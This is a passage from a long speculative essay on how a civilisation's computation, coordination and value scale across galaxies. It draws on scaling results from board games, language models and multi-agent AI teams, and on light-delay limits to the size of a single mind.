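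The same reasoning applies to events far apart in time. In a long strategy game, a player can move an army or rebuild a base, so where they are now eventually makes little difference. The player's stock of resources still matters, because it limits what can be built later. On this account, two situations have the same resources, in the relevant sense, if they leave an agent with the same long-run options. Agents with very different goals would then compete for the same things.

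This argument fits undifferentiated space well. If a civilisation is going to rearrange a galaxy's matter anyway, the amount of matter is far more important than its original arrangement. The argument doesn't establish how fast agency grows, though. Both k/(k + 1) and N log2 m increase as an agent gets more options or more cells, but k/(k + 1) soon levels off near 1, while N log2 m grows without limit.

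The argument also assumes that the agent can undo its earlier choices, as a player can when calling back an army. But a civilisation can't recover a galaxy that has moved out of reach. A thousand galaxies in one cluster may contain as much matter as a thousand scattered among separate groups, but after about 150 billion years only those in the cluster could still be used together. A useful summary therefore has to include where the matter is. It must also include what the civilisation knows, since Turner and colleagues' example shows that two agents with the same physical options can differ greatly in how many they are able to use.

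## Measuring what extra computation buys

A civilisation that spread from one galaxy to all 20 billion that light could reach would have about 20 billion times as much computation, if it used every galaxy equally well. This would barely help with problems that get harder very quickly as they grow, but it would allow about 20 billion times as much of some other kinds of work.

### Returns by type of task

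Suppose planners check every possibility to find the cheapest set of roads that connects 50 towns. There are about 3.6×10^81 ways to connect 50 towns without a redundant road, and each extra town multiplies that number by more than a hundred. If the computers of one galaxy could barely finish the search for 50 towns, those of 20 billion galaxies could finish it for only 54 in the same time.

Any exhaustive search has this problem, because each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. 2×10^10 is about 34 doublings, so the extra galaxies allow about 34 more choices. Quantum computers could search much faster than ordinary ones, but 2×10^10 times as many of them would still add only about 34 choices in a fixed time, because each machine would have to search its own share of the combinations.

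Other kinds of work become expensive more slowly. The table compares five, assuming that the methods and the running time stay the same.

| Task | How its cost grows | What 2×10^10 times the computation allows |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Doubles with each yes-or-no choice | 34 more choices |
| Simulating a fluid in three dimensions | As the fourth power of the resolution | About 380 times finer detail |
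| Solving simultaneous equations by the standard method | As the cube of the number of equations | About 2,700 times as many equations |
| Estimating an average from random samples | As the square of the precision | About 140,000 times the precision |
| Independent tasks of equal size | In proportion to their number | 20 billion times as many tasks |

The middle rows are optimistic for a civilisation spread between galaxies, because the parts of a large simulation have to keep exchanging results, which distant galaxies can't do. A search is much easier to share, because each galaxy can check its own combinations and only the one that finds the answer has to report it. With probes at 0.9c, about 2.1 billion galaxies could send a signal home, which is enough to add 31 choices to the search. The rest would have added very few more, so losing contact with them makes little difference to a search.

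### Work that has to happen in order

Some jobs include steps that can't start until earlier ones finish. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the benefit of extra hardware. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N processors divide the rest perfectly, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If the sequential share s is 1%, a hundred processors make the job about 50 times faster, and ten thousand make it 99 times faster. With 2×10^10 processors the factor is still just under 100, because the sequential 1% takes just as long. That many processors would achieve at least half their potential speed-up only if s were no more than about one part in 20 billion.

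Research often has such steps. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, and each takes a year, a hundred experiments take a century however many computers analyse the data. A civilization with more galaxies could run other experiments at the same time, but it could shorten this series only by guessing the results in advance.

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner extra hardware can finish a fixed job. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. A weather service with a faster computer still publishes its forecast each morning, but it divides the atmosphere into smaller cells. If the sequential part stays the same size while the rest of the job grows, the work done in a given time can rise almost in proportion to the hardware. A civilisation with billions of years may care much more about the total amount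 of work than about speed, so Amdahl's law is a weaker objection to expansion than it first appears.

### Computation and winning at board games

These calculations apply when people know how the computation needed for a problem grows. For learning and strategy, they have to measure it. In an early experiment, described in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the board game Hex. Players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex suits this experiment because the board can be any size, and Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved copies of the programs at different stages of training and had each pair of copies play 1,024 matches.

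Extra training did nothing at first, while the programs were still playing at random. Their skill then rose steadily with each doubling of computation until they played perfectly. During that rise, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. The chance of winning depended on the ratio of the players' computation, so a program had to keep doubling its computation to keep improving its chances by the same amount.

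The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that pattern held for larger boards, 2×10^10 times the computation would extend perfect play from a 9×9 board to about 21×21. This is a substantial gain, but far smaller than the increase in computation.

Jones also varied how far the programs searched ahead during a game. Each tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a fifteenfold increase in computation during play, until the program was looking at only a single position. Jones's explanation is that a program has to solve only the position on the board during play, while training has to prepare it for every position that might arise. A civilisation with many galaxies would have a further reason to favour training, because it could train a program in one galaxy and send the result to the others.

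*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found the same kind of relationship in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. It also explains why the same results can look like either diminishing or steady returns. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, rise with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation adds a fixed number of points. But adding a fixed number of points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount, so the odds rise as a power of computation and don't level off until play is perfect.

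### Measurements on recent AI systems

Language models provide newer evidence on a wider range of tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much better six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, do when they can work for longer. They gave each model a much larger budget of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the usual tests allow.

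Each model attempted each task ten times and could keep submitting new answers within an attempt. In half the attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was right. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. For the medical questions, which allow partial credit, they took the best score. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

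| Test | Increase over the usual maximum budget | Gain in percentage points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mathematics (FrontierMath) | 10 times | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 78 times | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.03 |

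The return per doubling was about a hundred times higher in mathematics than on the medical questions. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most when a model can use it to search, use tools or check its work. The figures are rough because the gains varied widely between models and the mathematics test had only twelve problems. The researchers also warn that a flat result may reflect how they ran a test rather than the task itself.

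The researchers then compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. This resembles the choice between one large project and separate projects in different galaxies. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on the expert-knowledge exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% in mathematics, where three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

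In mathematics, splitting the work into separate attempts helped only when the total reached about nine million tokens, or almost a million per attempt. An entire galaxy's resources, applied to one problem for a million years, would probably exceed any such minimum. But repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but may be very hard for a question of policy or philosophy.

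The gain from extra computation can also change as an agent gets more of it. In a comment on the forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord estimates by eye from a graph that the length of the tasks some models can complete at first grows as fast as the fifth power of computation, so doubling the computation would let them complete tasks that take a person 32 times as long. Beyond a certain budget, the same models improve much more slowly. Measuring only the early part of the curve would therefore greatly overestimate the value of more computation, while measuring only the later part would underestimate it.

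Newer models also made better use of large budgets. On the mathematics test, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally continued to gain. McFadyen and colleagues found that progress between generations came mainly from solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. The rate at which computation turns into ability therefore varies even on one test, because a better design can make the next doubling of computation more useful.

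### What better methods can replace

A better method can help more than any number of galaxies. The planners with 50 towns can avoid an exhaustive search by listing the 1,225 possible direct roads from cheapest to most expensive. They then go down the list and build each road unless it would join two towns that are already connected. This always finds the cheapest network, and an ordinary laptop can do it in a fraction of a second. For many other problems nobody knows a comparable shortcut, but a civilisation should look hard for one before settling a billion galaxies to do a calculation.

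Better methods and machines can quickly reduce the resources a task needs, as the falling cost of using AI shows. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of computing power. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

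If the cost kept falling 13-fold a year, it would drop by a factor of 2×10^10 in a little over nine years, and a fixed budget would gain as much as from adding all the reachable galaxies. But we shouldn't expect that rate to last, because the fall slows as a given level of performance gets older. Roodman and Bye found that the annual fall was about 75-fold just after models first reached a score and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

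The rate also depends heavily on how economists measure it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by only about half each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling. The price per token fell, but models that reason at length used more tokens for each task. For a civilisation deciding how to use its galaxies, the price per task is more relevant than the price per token. But if a model uses the extra tokens to do a better job, there can be real improvement even when the price per task is stable.

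Measurements of AI training also make it hard to credit progress to computation alone. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its average prediction error is called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

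Under standard scaling laws, the decline should slow down instead. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, so later reductions are smaller. If the change is real, something other than a steady increase in computation must explain it.

One explanation for the jump is that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). If so, much of the jump comes from a delayed increase in computation. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that it is possible because the sample of code was small. The data therefore don't show that computation suddenly became seven times as productive.

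Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn, for instance, to write code and solve scientific problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. That stage also uses computation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of computation from that of ideas, but it does show that capability depends on how a developer uses its computation as well as how much it has.

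### Improving at a task and beating a rival

A small improvement can decide a contest. Jones describes a model that reproduces the result in Hex. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, because it makes two-thirds of the draws and each is equally likely to be the highest.

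Suppose each draw produces a plan whose quality is a random number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. On average, the best of 1,000 plans scores about 0.9990 and the best of 2,000 scores about 0.9995. A player working alone therefore gains little from a second thousand draws. But if the player is competing against a rival with 1,000 draws and only the better plan wins, the extra draws raise the player's chance of winning from one-half to two-thirds.

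*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related point that whether weaker AI systems are catching up with stronger ones can depend on the measure. In the example above, the two players' plans are almost equal in quality, but one falls short of perfection by twice as much as the other. If a civilisation wants a good plan for its own use, the relevant measure is the difference in quality. The ratio of the shortfalls would matter more if each shortfall were a chance of disaster that the civilisation had to take millions of times.

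In the model, how much an extra galaxy would help in a contest also depends on how many each side already has. If two civilisations had one galaxy each and one gained a second, it would have a two-thirds chance of winning. If each had a billion, one more would leave the odds almost exactly even, and its owner would need another billion to reach two-thirds. A single extra galaxy could still decide the contest if the larger side always won, as in an auction where the highest bidder takes everything.

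Extra computation also stops helping once both sides can play perfectly. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one can draw on a billion galaxies for computation. Real conflicts are much more complicated, but some may have a best strategy that both sides can find with part of their resources. The outcome would then depend on their material strength and position rather than on which side has more computation.

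Finally, if two equal rivals both double their computation, neither becomes more likely to win. Each has a strong reason to expand, but expansion may leave both no better off. Evidence that extra computation helps a competitor win therefore can't show that a civilisation without rivals would benefit from it.

### The limits of present evidence

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a galaxy. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 operations, and McFadyen and colleagues used at most 625 times the usual budget. If one bit erasure counts as one operation, computers around a single star running at Landauer's limit could do about 10^47 operations each second, which is 10^30 times as many as Jones's largest run used in total. Bostrom's total for the reachable universe is 10^68 times as large as that run.

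Jones gives some reason to trust modest extrapolation. Results on small boards accurately predicted results on larger ones, and including more board sizes improved the predictions. But all the boards had the same rules, and perfect play was always the upper limit. In the steady part of the curve, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, 2×10^10 times as much computation would add more than 5,000 points, which is impossible for a program that already plays perfectly.

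The tests of language models have the same problem. At 3.5 percentage points per doubling, 34 doublings would add about 120 points to a mathematics score that can't exceed 100. A civilisation could write a harder test, but the scores would depend on how hard the new problems were. We therefore can't tell from present systems how much computation would help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

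They do show that returns can vary enormously between tasks, and that a trend can stop when it reaches the limit of the task. The mathematical results are more likely to hold at very large scales. Even on a computer as large as a galaxy, an exhaustive search will double in size with each extra yes-or-no choice, and two independent jobs of equal size will take twice as much work as one.

### Many separate projects

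Those independent jobs are the strongest argument that what a civilisation can do grows in proportion to its computation. Suppose a civilisation has a long list of projects that each take one galaxy a million years. With 20 billion galaxies, it can complete 20 billion of them in a million years. The galaxies don't have to exchange messages while they work, and no project has to wait for another. The returns don't diminish, because each galaxy starts a new project instead of adding to an old one.

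If each project instead takes twice as much computation as the one before, a budget 2×10^10 times as large would complete only about 34 more projects. Research may be more like this if people solve the easy problems first, while building homes or running simulated minds, as in Bostrom's calculation, is more like a series of equally demanding projects.

The projects also have to be worth doing separately. Good lives for different people can add up across galaxies, but a theorem only needs to be proved once. To get discoveries from all its galaxies, a civilisation would need billions of different questions, each hard enough to require a galaxy's resources but easy enough to make progress on with them.

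## Finding how large a single agent can be

Separate projects can run in billions of galaxies without any communication between them, but a single agent of that size would need its parts to share information and aims closely enough to act on one plan. How large such an agent can grow depends on how quickly its parts can reach one another and whether distant parts keep to the plan when nobody can check on them.

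### How delay grows with size

Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal needs a minimum time to cross any system. In the table, one exchange is a signal sent across the full width of the system and a reply.

| System | Width | Time for light to cross | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds | About 370 million a year |
| The Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 17 minutes | About 16,000 a year |
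| The Milky Way | 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | One every 200,000 years |

At constant density, a system's matter grows as the cube of its radius, while the number of exchanges it can make across it per second falls in inverse proportion to the radius. A system ten times as wide has 1,000 times as much matter but can make only a tenth as many exchanges in a year. It does 10,000 times as much computing between exchanges, because it has 1,000 times as many processors and each runs for ten times as long. A large system therefore does most of its thinking locally, long before the results can reach its far side.

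The parts of a larger system can also share a smaller fraction of what they compute. If each square metre of a surface through the middle can carry a limited number of signals, the capacity between the two halves grows as the square of the radius, while the computing in each half grows as the cube. In a system ten times as wide, each half can therefore send the other only a tenth as large a share of its results.

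Expanding beyond one galaxy adds more delay than this rule implies, because galaxies are far apart. A billion times as much matter at constant density would fill a sphere 1,000 times as wide, but a billion galaxies at their average spacing take up a sphere more than 100,000 times as wide as the Milky Way.

Heat also forces computers apart, because a swarm around a single source of energy has to be large enough to stay cool. At a fixed temperature, the power it can use grows only as the square of its radius. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, consider minds that run on the energy of matter falling into giant black holes. Near a very bright black hole with a million times the Sun's mass, a radiator would have to be about three light-years away to stay at 300 K. A message across a swarm of that size and its reply would take about 13 years. Near a quiet black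 hole like the one at the centre of the Milky Way, the machines could be about 100 times as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun, and a message and its reply would take just over two days. Curtis and colleagues suggest that delay may matter more than power in deciding whether such a swarm is one mind or a loose federation.

### One mind or many

Whether a delay is long depends on how fast the mind thinks. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system needs for one basic step. For the human brain, the ratio is about 1. The brain is roughly 0.1 metres wide and its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond, which is also about how long a neuron takes to respond.

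The brain as a whole acts over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg infers that a human-like mind running on a computer at normal speed could span about 30,000 km before signal delays slowed it down. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) gives a similar limit of 10,000 to 100,000 km, assuming that a unified mind must integrate its parts within 0.1 to 0.5 seconds.

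Faster minds would have to be smaller. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* considers people who think a million times as fast as we do. To get a reply within what feels to them like two seconds, they would have to live within about 300 metres of each other. The paper therefore predicts that future populations will crowd into small spheres cooled by the deep ocean, rather than surround a star with computers.

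A mind could be enormous if it ran slowly enough. By Sandberg's reasoning, a human-like mind as wide as the Milky Way would have to run about 30 trillion times slower than ours, so one second of its experience would take a million years. Ten trillion years, during which the smallest stars could still be burning, would feel to it like four months.

A comment on *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a LessWrong post, objects that it doesn't matter how long a process seems to an AI, only whether the result is worth having. That seems right for an agent that faces no threats. But on the fastest estimates, somebody else's probes could fill the Galaxy in what would seem to this mind like about four seconds.

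Sandberg has a better answer to delay, which is to divide decisions among levels. People react quickly even though their brains are slow as a whole, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement and the higher levels step in only when needed. A larger mind could have more levels. The part on each planet might make some decisions within a second, the part in each star system might make others within a day, and the top level might set a general direction every few hundred thousand years.

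It is hard to say whether this would be one mind. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) suggests that digital minds in close contact might merge, and that the distinction between one and many could become less useful. A system ten times as wide could be divided into 1,000 minds of the original size, each able to consult all its parts ten times as often as the large mind could. The civilisation would lose only the thoughts that needed a single mind of the full size.

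A single plan can cover a much larger region than a single mind, because parts that agreed on it beforehand can carry it out without talking. The limit is how soon events make the plan obsolete. If the whole system must respond within a time t to something that happens anywhere in it, it can be at most

width = ct / 2

since the news has to cross the system and the new orders have to come back. An agent that must respond within an hour can be 3.6 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. With a century to respond, it can be 50 light-years wide, and with a million years, 500,000 light-years, which is enough for the Milky Way but not for Andromeda as well. Splitting into several agents doesn't avoid the limit if they still want to decide together, as *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out. But in undifferentiated space without rivals, very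 little might happen that required a common response, so a plan could stay useful for a long time.

### Coordination costs and copies

Problems of organisation have limited the size of states at scales far too small for the speed of light to matter. Millidge asks why no ancient empire took over the world, when each conquest provided soldiers and taxes for the next. He answers that a pharaoh has to rule through other people. The general he sends may decide to become pharaoh himself, and the officials who collect his taxes may keep them. Economists call this the principal–agent problem.

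An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general. The copy would start with the same aims, and the two could exchange mental states directly instead of putting everything into words. Millidge thinks this might make coordination so much easier that minds would combine into far larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals. Light delay would then limit their size. He estimates that a mind that coordinates over minutes to hours could have a radius of 1 to 10 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

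Beyond that distance, the mind would have to rely on successors. Exchanging a question and answer with even the nearest star would take more than eight years. The size of the mind's territory would therefore depend on how reliably it could give its successors lasting aims. Millidge argues that the mind would have no reason to send a probe if it expected the probe to abandon those aims.

Better communication can also favour smaller units, because it makes outsiders easier to deal with. Cheap telephones and computers could have broken companies up into networks of small contractors, but many companies grew instead. Millidge thinks this is partly because work such as original research is hard to specify and check, which makes trusted employees more useful than contractors. He expects the distinction between employees and contractors to disappear if coordination ever becomes nearly perfect. One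 could accurately describe a liver cell either as a trader that buys everything except its own speciality or as part of an animal. He also accepts that minds might refuse to merge because they value independence, or might band together against any group that became too large.

Copies have another weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave the same questions to teams of up to thirty AI agents, which could revise their answers after reading each other's. They then worked out how many independent answers the team's answers amounted to:

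N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is how closely their answers agree, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. When copies of one small model debated hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85, so an unlimited number of copies would amount to about 1.2 independent agents. On mathematical word problems the limit was about 1.8. Combining three different models raised these limits to about 1.9 and 2.9.

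These figures apply to many agents answering one question, so they don't show that copies are bad at dividing up different jobs. A civilisation doesn't need its copies to disagree in order to build a billion solar collectors. But if it wants many independent opinions on a question, it needs different kinds of minds, which may be harder to keep to one plan.

### How distant copies drift apart

Suppose probes reach the edge of the settled region in about 3,000 hops of five million light-years each. If every settlement passes on the original aims with 99.9% reliability, only about 5% of the settlements at the edge will still have them. Careful checking could prevent most copying errors, but it is harder to control how a mind changes after it arrives, since it may keep learning for billions of years. Preventing all change might leave the mind unable to deal with anything its designers had not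 foreseen.

Even a very small chance of drift adds up over many galaxies. If each of 15 billion settled galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning the plan, about 15 would do so on average, and the chance that none did would be about three in ten million. If those 15 only went their own way, the civilisation would barely be affected. Millidge compares such drift to cancer, in which cells start to reproduce for themselves at the body's expense. On that comparison, the danger depends on whether those who abandon the plan can spread.

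Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that a distant government couldn't deal with rebels by punishing them, since news of an offence might take millions of years to arrive. It proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian would enforce a few universal rules in its settlement, accept changes to those rules from legitimate authorities, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guardian on board.

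This moves the problem of delegation from the settlers to the guardians. Forethought recognises that identical guardians would all share any flaw in the design, while using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that guardians would enforce only the agreed rules. The guardians also wouldn't make the civilisation a single agent, because the settlements would obey the same prohibitions but could otherwise pursue completely different goals.

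A government that doubts it can control settlements may prefer not to found any. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) examines the physical limits on a state's authority over other star systems, and notes that the Outer Space Treaty already restricts territorial expansion by states. A more far-reaching claim is that no government in the Solar System could effectively rule settlements beyond the few nearest stars. A government might therefore send machines that could collect energy and materials and bring them home, but couldn't found a self-sufficient community. Moving the resources would waste some of them, but the government might prefer a small stock under its direct control to a large one held by people it couldn't govern.

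The case for fetching is weaker if the government can reliably fix the settlers' values, because then it can get what it wants without direct control. To be worth sending to many stars, the machines would also have to copy themselves, repair breakdowns and run mines for centuries without help. A government that could trust them to do all this and still send everything home would already have solved much of the problem of trusting settlers.

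### Stored solutions and the frontier

Millidge has a second argument about where independent agency will be needed. A mind can solve a problem from scratch or reuse an existing solution. He pictures a civilisation's solved problems as a sphere, with new work happening at the surface and everything inside available to look up. The ratio of surface to volume is 3/r, so a sphere with ten times the radius has a tenth as much surface per unit of volume. As knowledge accumulates, fresh problem-solving becomes a smaller share of what the civilisation does.

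People already reuse old solutions. Most look up how to repair a tap, and researchers read earlier work before starting their own. Reuse takes work, because people have to find the old solution and adapt it, and somebody has to maintain it as formats and languages change. Many websites from the 1990s no longer work. Millidge compares knowledge to machinery in an economic model of growth, where a society's stock of machines stops growing when all its investment goes to maintenance. A mature civilisation might similarly spend much of its effort understanding and updating its own archives.

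He infers that minds in the interior would specialise until they could no longer manage alone, like cells in a body. Independent agency there would shift to the larger unit that the specialists formed together. Probes at the frontier would have to remain self-sufficient, because a probe with an unfamiliar problem can't wait millions of years for advice.

The sphere is only a metaphor, as Millidge says, and even within it the amount of new problem-solving grows, since ten times the radius gives 100 times the surface. Reusing a solution also doesn't reduce agency, since someone who follows a recipe still gets the bread. The argument explains who will need to think independently more convincingly than it explains how much a civilisation can do. If space is much the same everywhere, even the frontier may need less original thought than Millidge expects, because a probe could bring solutions that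 worked in a thousand similar galaxies. The probe would need independence mainly for rare surprises, such as a planet with its own life.

### What happens when AI teams grow

AI agents offer a small-scale test of how much is lost to coordination when light delay is negligible. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Depending on the kind of team, members worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator while also communicating directly with each other. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from three companies. They kept the instructions and tools the same and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent.

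| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the effect on the business. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps had to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but neither step helped. The worst team, whose members worked separately, succeeded 17% of the time. The average effect of using a team, across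 all tasks and kinds of team, was almost exactly zero.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs how much extra work errors caused. On this index, where a single agent scores 1, teams with a coordinator scored 4.4 and teams whose members worked separately scored 17.2. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

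In a further test, the researchers varied the number of agents from one to nine. The weaker of two Google models did best with seven agents, and the stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. The number of turns a team needed grew roughly as its size to the power of 1.7. By that formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with about seven for an agent working alone.

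Other experiments have found similar limits. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as teams grew, and accuracy in abstract algebra and formal logic fell by about 27% between one agent and eight. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling a group from ten agents to twenty usually increased the number of tasks it completed, but its efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for one model and from 95.4% to 46.8% for another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have blamed such results on repetitive answers and a lack of variety as well as on coordination overhead. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares the teams' difficulties to those of computer networks, where machines may hold conflicting versions of the same information or wait for the slowest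 one to finish.

We can infer very little about galaxies from this evidence. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation among more agents, whereas a civilisation that gains a galaxy gains more computation. Their teams had at most nine members, and their statistical model explained less than half of the variation in performance. If their formula for turns applied to a billion agents, each would need about nine million turns, but nobody would organise that many agents like a committee. Kim and colleagues leave open whether larger groups would specialise or form useful hierarchies. The experiments do show that adding agents can make a team perform worse even when messages arrive almost instantly, and that the result depends heavily on whether the work can be divided.

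### Rival answers to what agency scales with

Computation is one of several things that might determine how much a civilisation can bring about. The table lists five candidates and the predictions that follow from each.

| Agency might scale with | Reason | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | It allows more searching, forecasting and parallel work | The civilisation with the most computation achieves the most, wherever its computers are |
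| Accumulated knowledge | A solution is cheap to reuse | An old civilisation with one galaxy can outperform a young one with many |
| The scale and turnover time of selection | Competition favours groups that cooperate and plans that pay off in time | Cooperation extends as far as groups survive or fail together, and planning as far ahead as they can expect to survive |
| Communication bandwidth relative to delay | Parts can act together only if news arrives while it is still useful | A compact cluster outperforms the same matter spread over a wide region |
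| Fidelity of delegation | An agent can act through others that keep its aims | Reach ends where successors become unreliable, even if there is more matter beyond |

Computation is a flawed measure of an agent's size because it counts disconnected computers as if they belonged to one agent. Results from most of the galaxies that fast probes settle could never reach home, so the computers there would add nothing to what anyone at home could do.

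Some experimental evidence suggests that agency scales with knowledge. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes AI teams that could store what they learned from a series of tasks. With one model, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task. But a civilisation can copy knowledge with almost no resources, so a lead may not last if others can get hold of that knowledge. Eventually, everyone may also know nearly everything useful, and a civilisation could then do more only by acquiring more matter.

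In the argument from selection, a company can invest for ten years if no competitor could bankrupt it sooner, and ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together. Galaxies that expansion has separated would never compete, so selection wouldn't favor cooperation between them, though it wouldn't interrupt their plans either. The best objection is that humans evolved in small groups but now cooperate in countries of millions and have sent rockets to the Moon. Intelligent agents seem able to extend their aims far beyond the scale at which selection shaped them.

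Bandwidth and delay matter most for work that needs constant discussion, and many projects don't need it. One short message can be more useful than many long ones if it contains the proof everyone was looking for. Settlements that never communicate can also coordinate by following a plan made in advance.

Such a plan works only if the settlements keep to it, so fidelity of delegation is the most promising of the five at distances where discussion is too slow. It can't replace the others, because even a probe that follows its instructions perfectly achieves nothing without matter to work with. Perfect fidelity would also preserve any mistake in the original aims, and a civilisation that discovered the mistake later would have no way to tell the settlements in most of its galaxies.

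## Deciding how value grows with resources

A civilisation that can't act as a single agent across billions of galaxies may still want them, because the lives and societies in each one could be valuable in themselves. How much it should give up to get them depends on how fast value rises with resources.

### Linear and bounded value

On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, are worth twice as much. As Forethought points out in *No Easy Eutopia*, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling however many resources a civilisation uses. A simple curve with this shape is

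value = r / (r + 1)

where r is the number of flourishing solar systems and the ceiling is 1. The table compares the two views, using Forethought's figure of 10^22 reachable stars and treating each star as a possible solar system.

| Flourishing solar systems | Linear value, as a share of the maximum | Bounded value, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-22 | 50% |
| 10 | 10^-21 | 91% |
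| 1,000 | 10^-19 | 99.9% |
| 500 billion (an average galaxy) | One 20-billionth | All but two parts in a trillion |
| 10^22 (everything within reach) | 100% | All but one part in 10^22 |

On this curve, most of the Milky Way is hardly worth having, and other galaxies add even less. But value can be bounded without leveling off so early. If value reached half its ceiling at 10^22 solar systems instead of at one, the second half of the reachable universe would still add half as much as the first.

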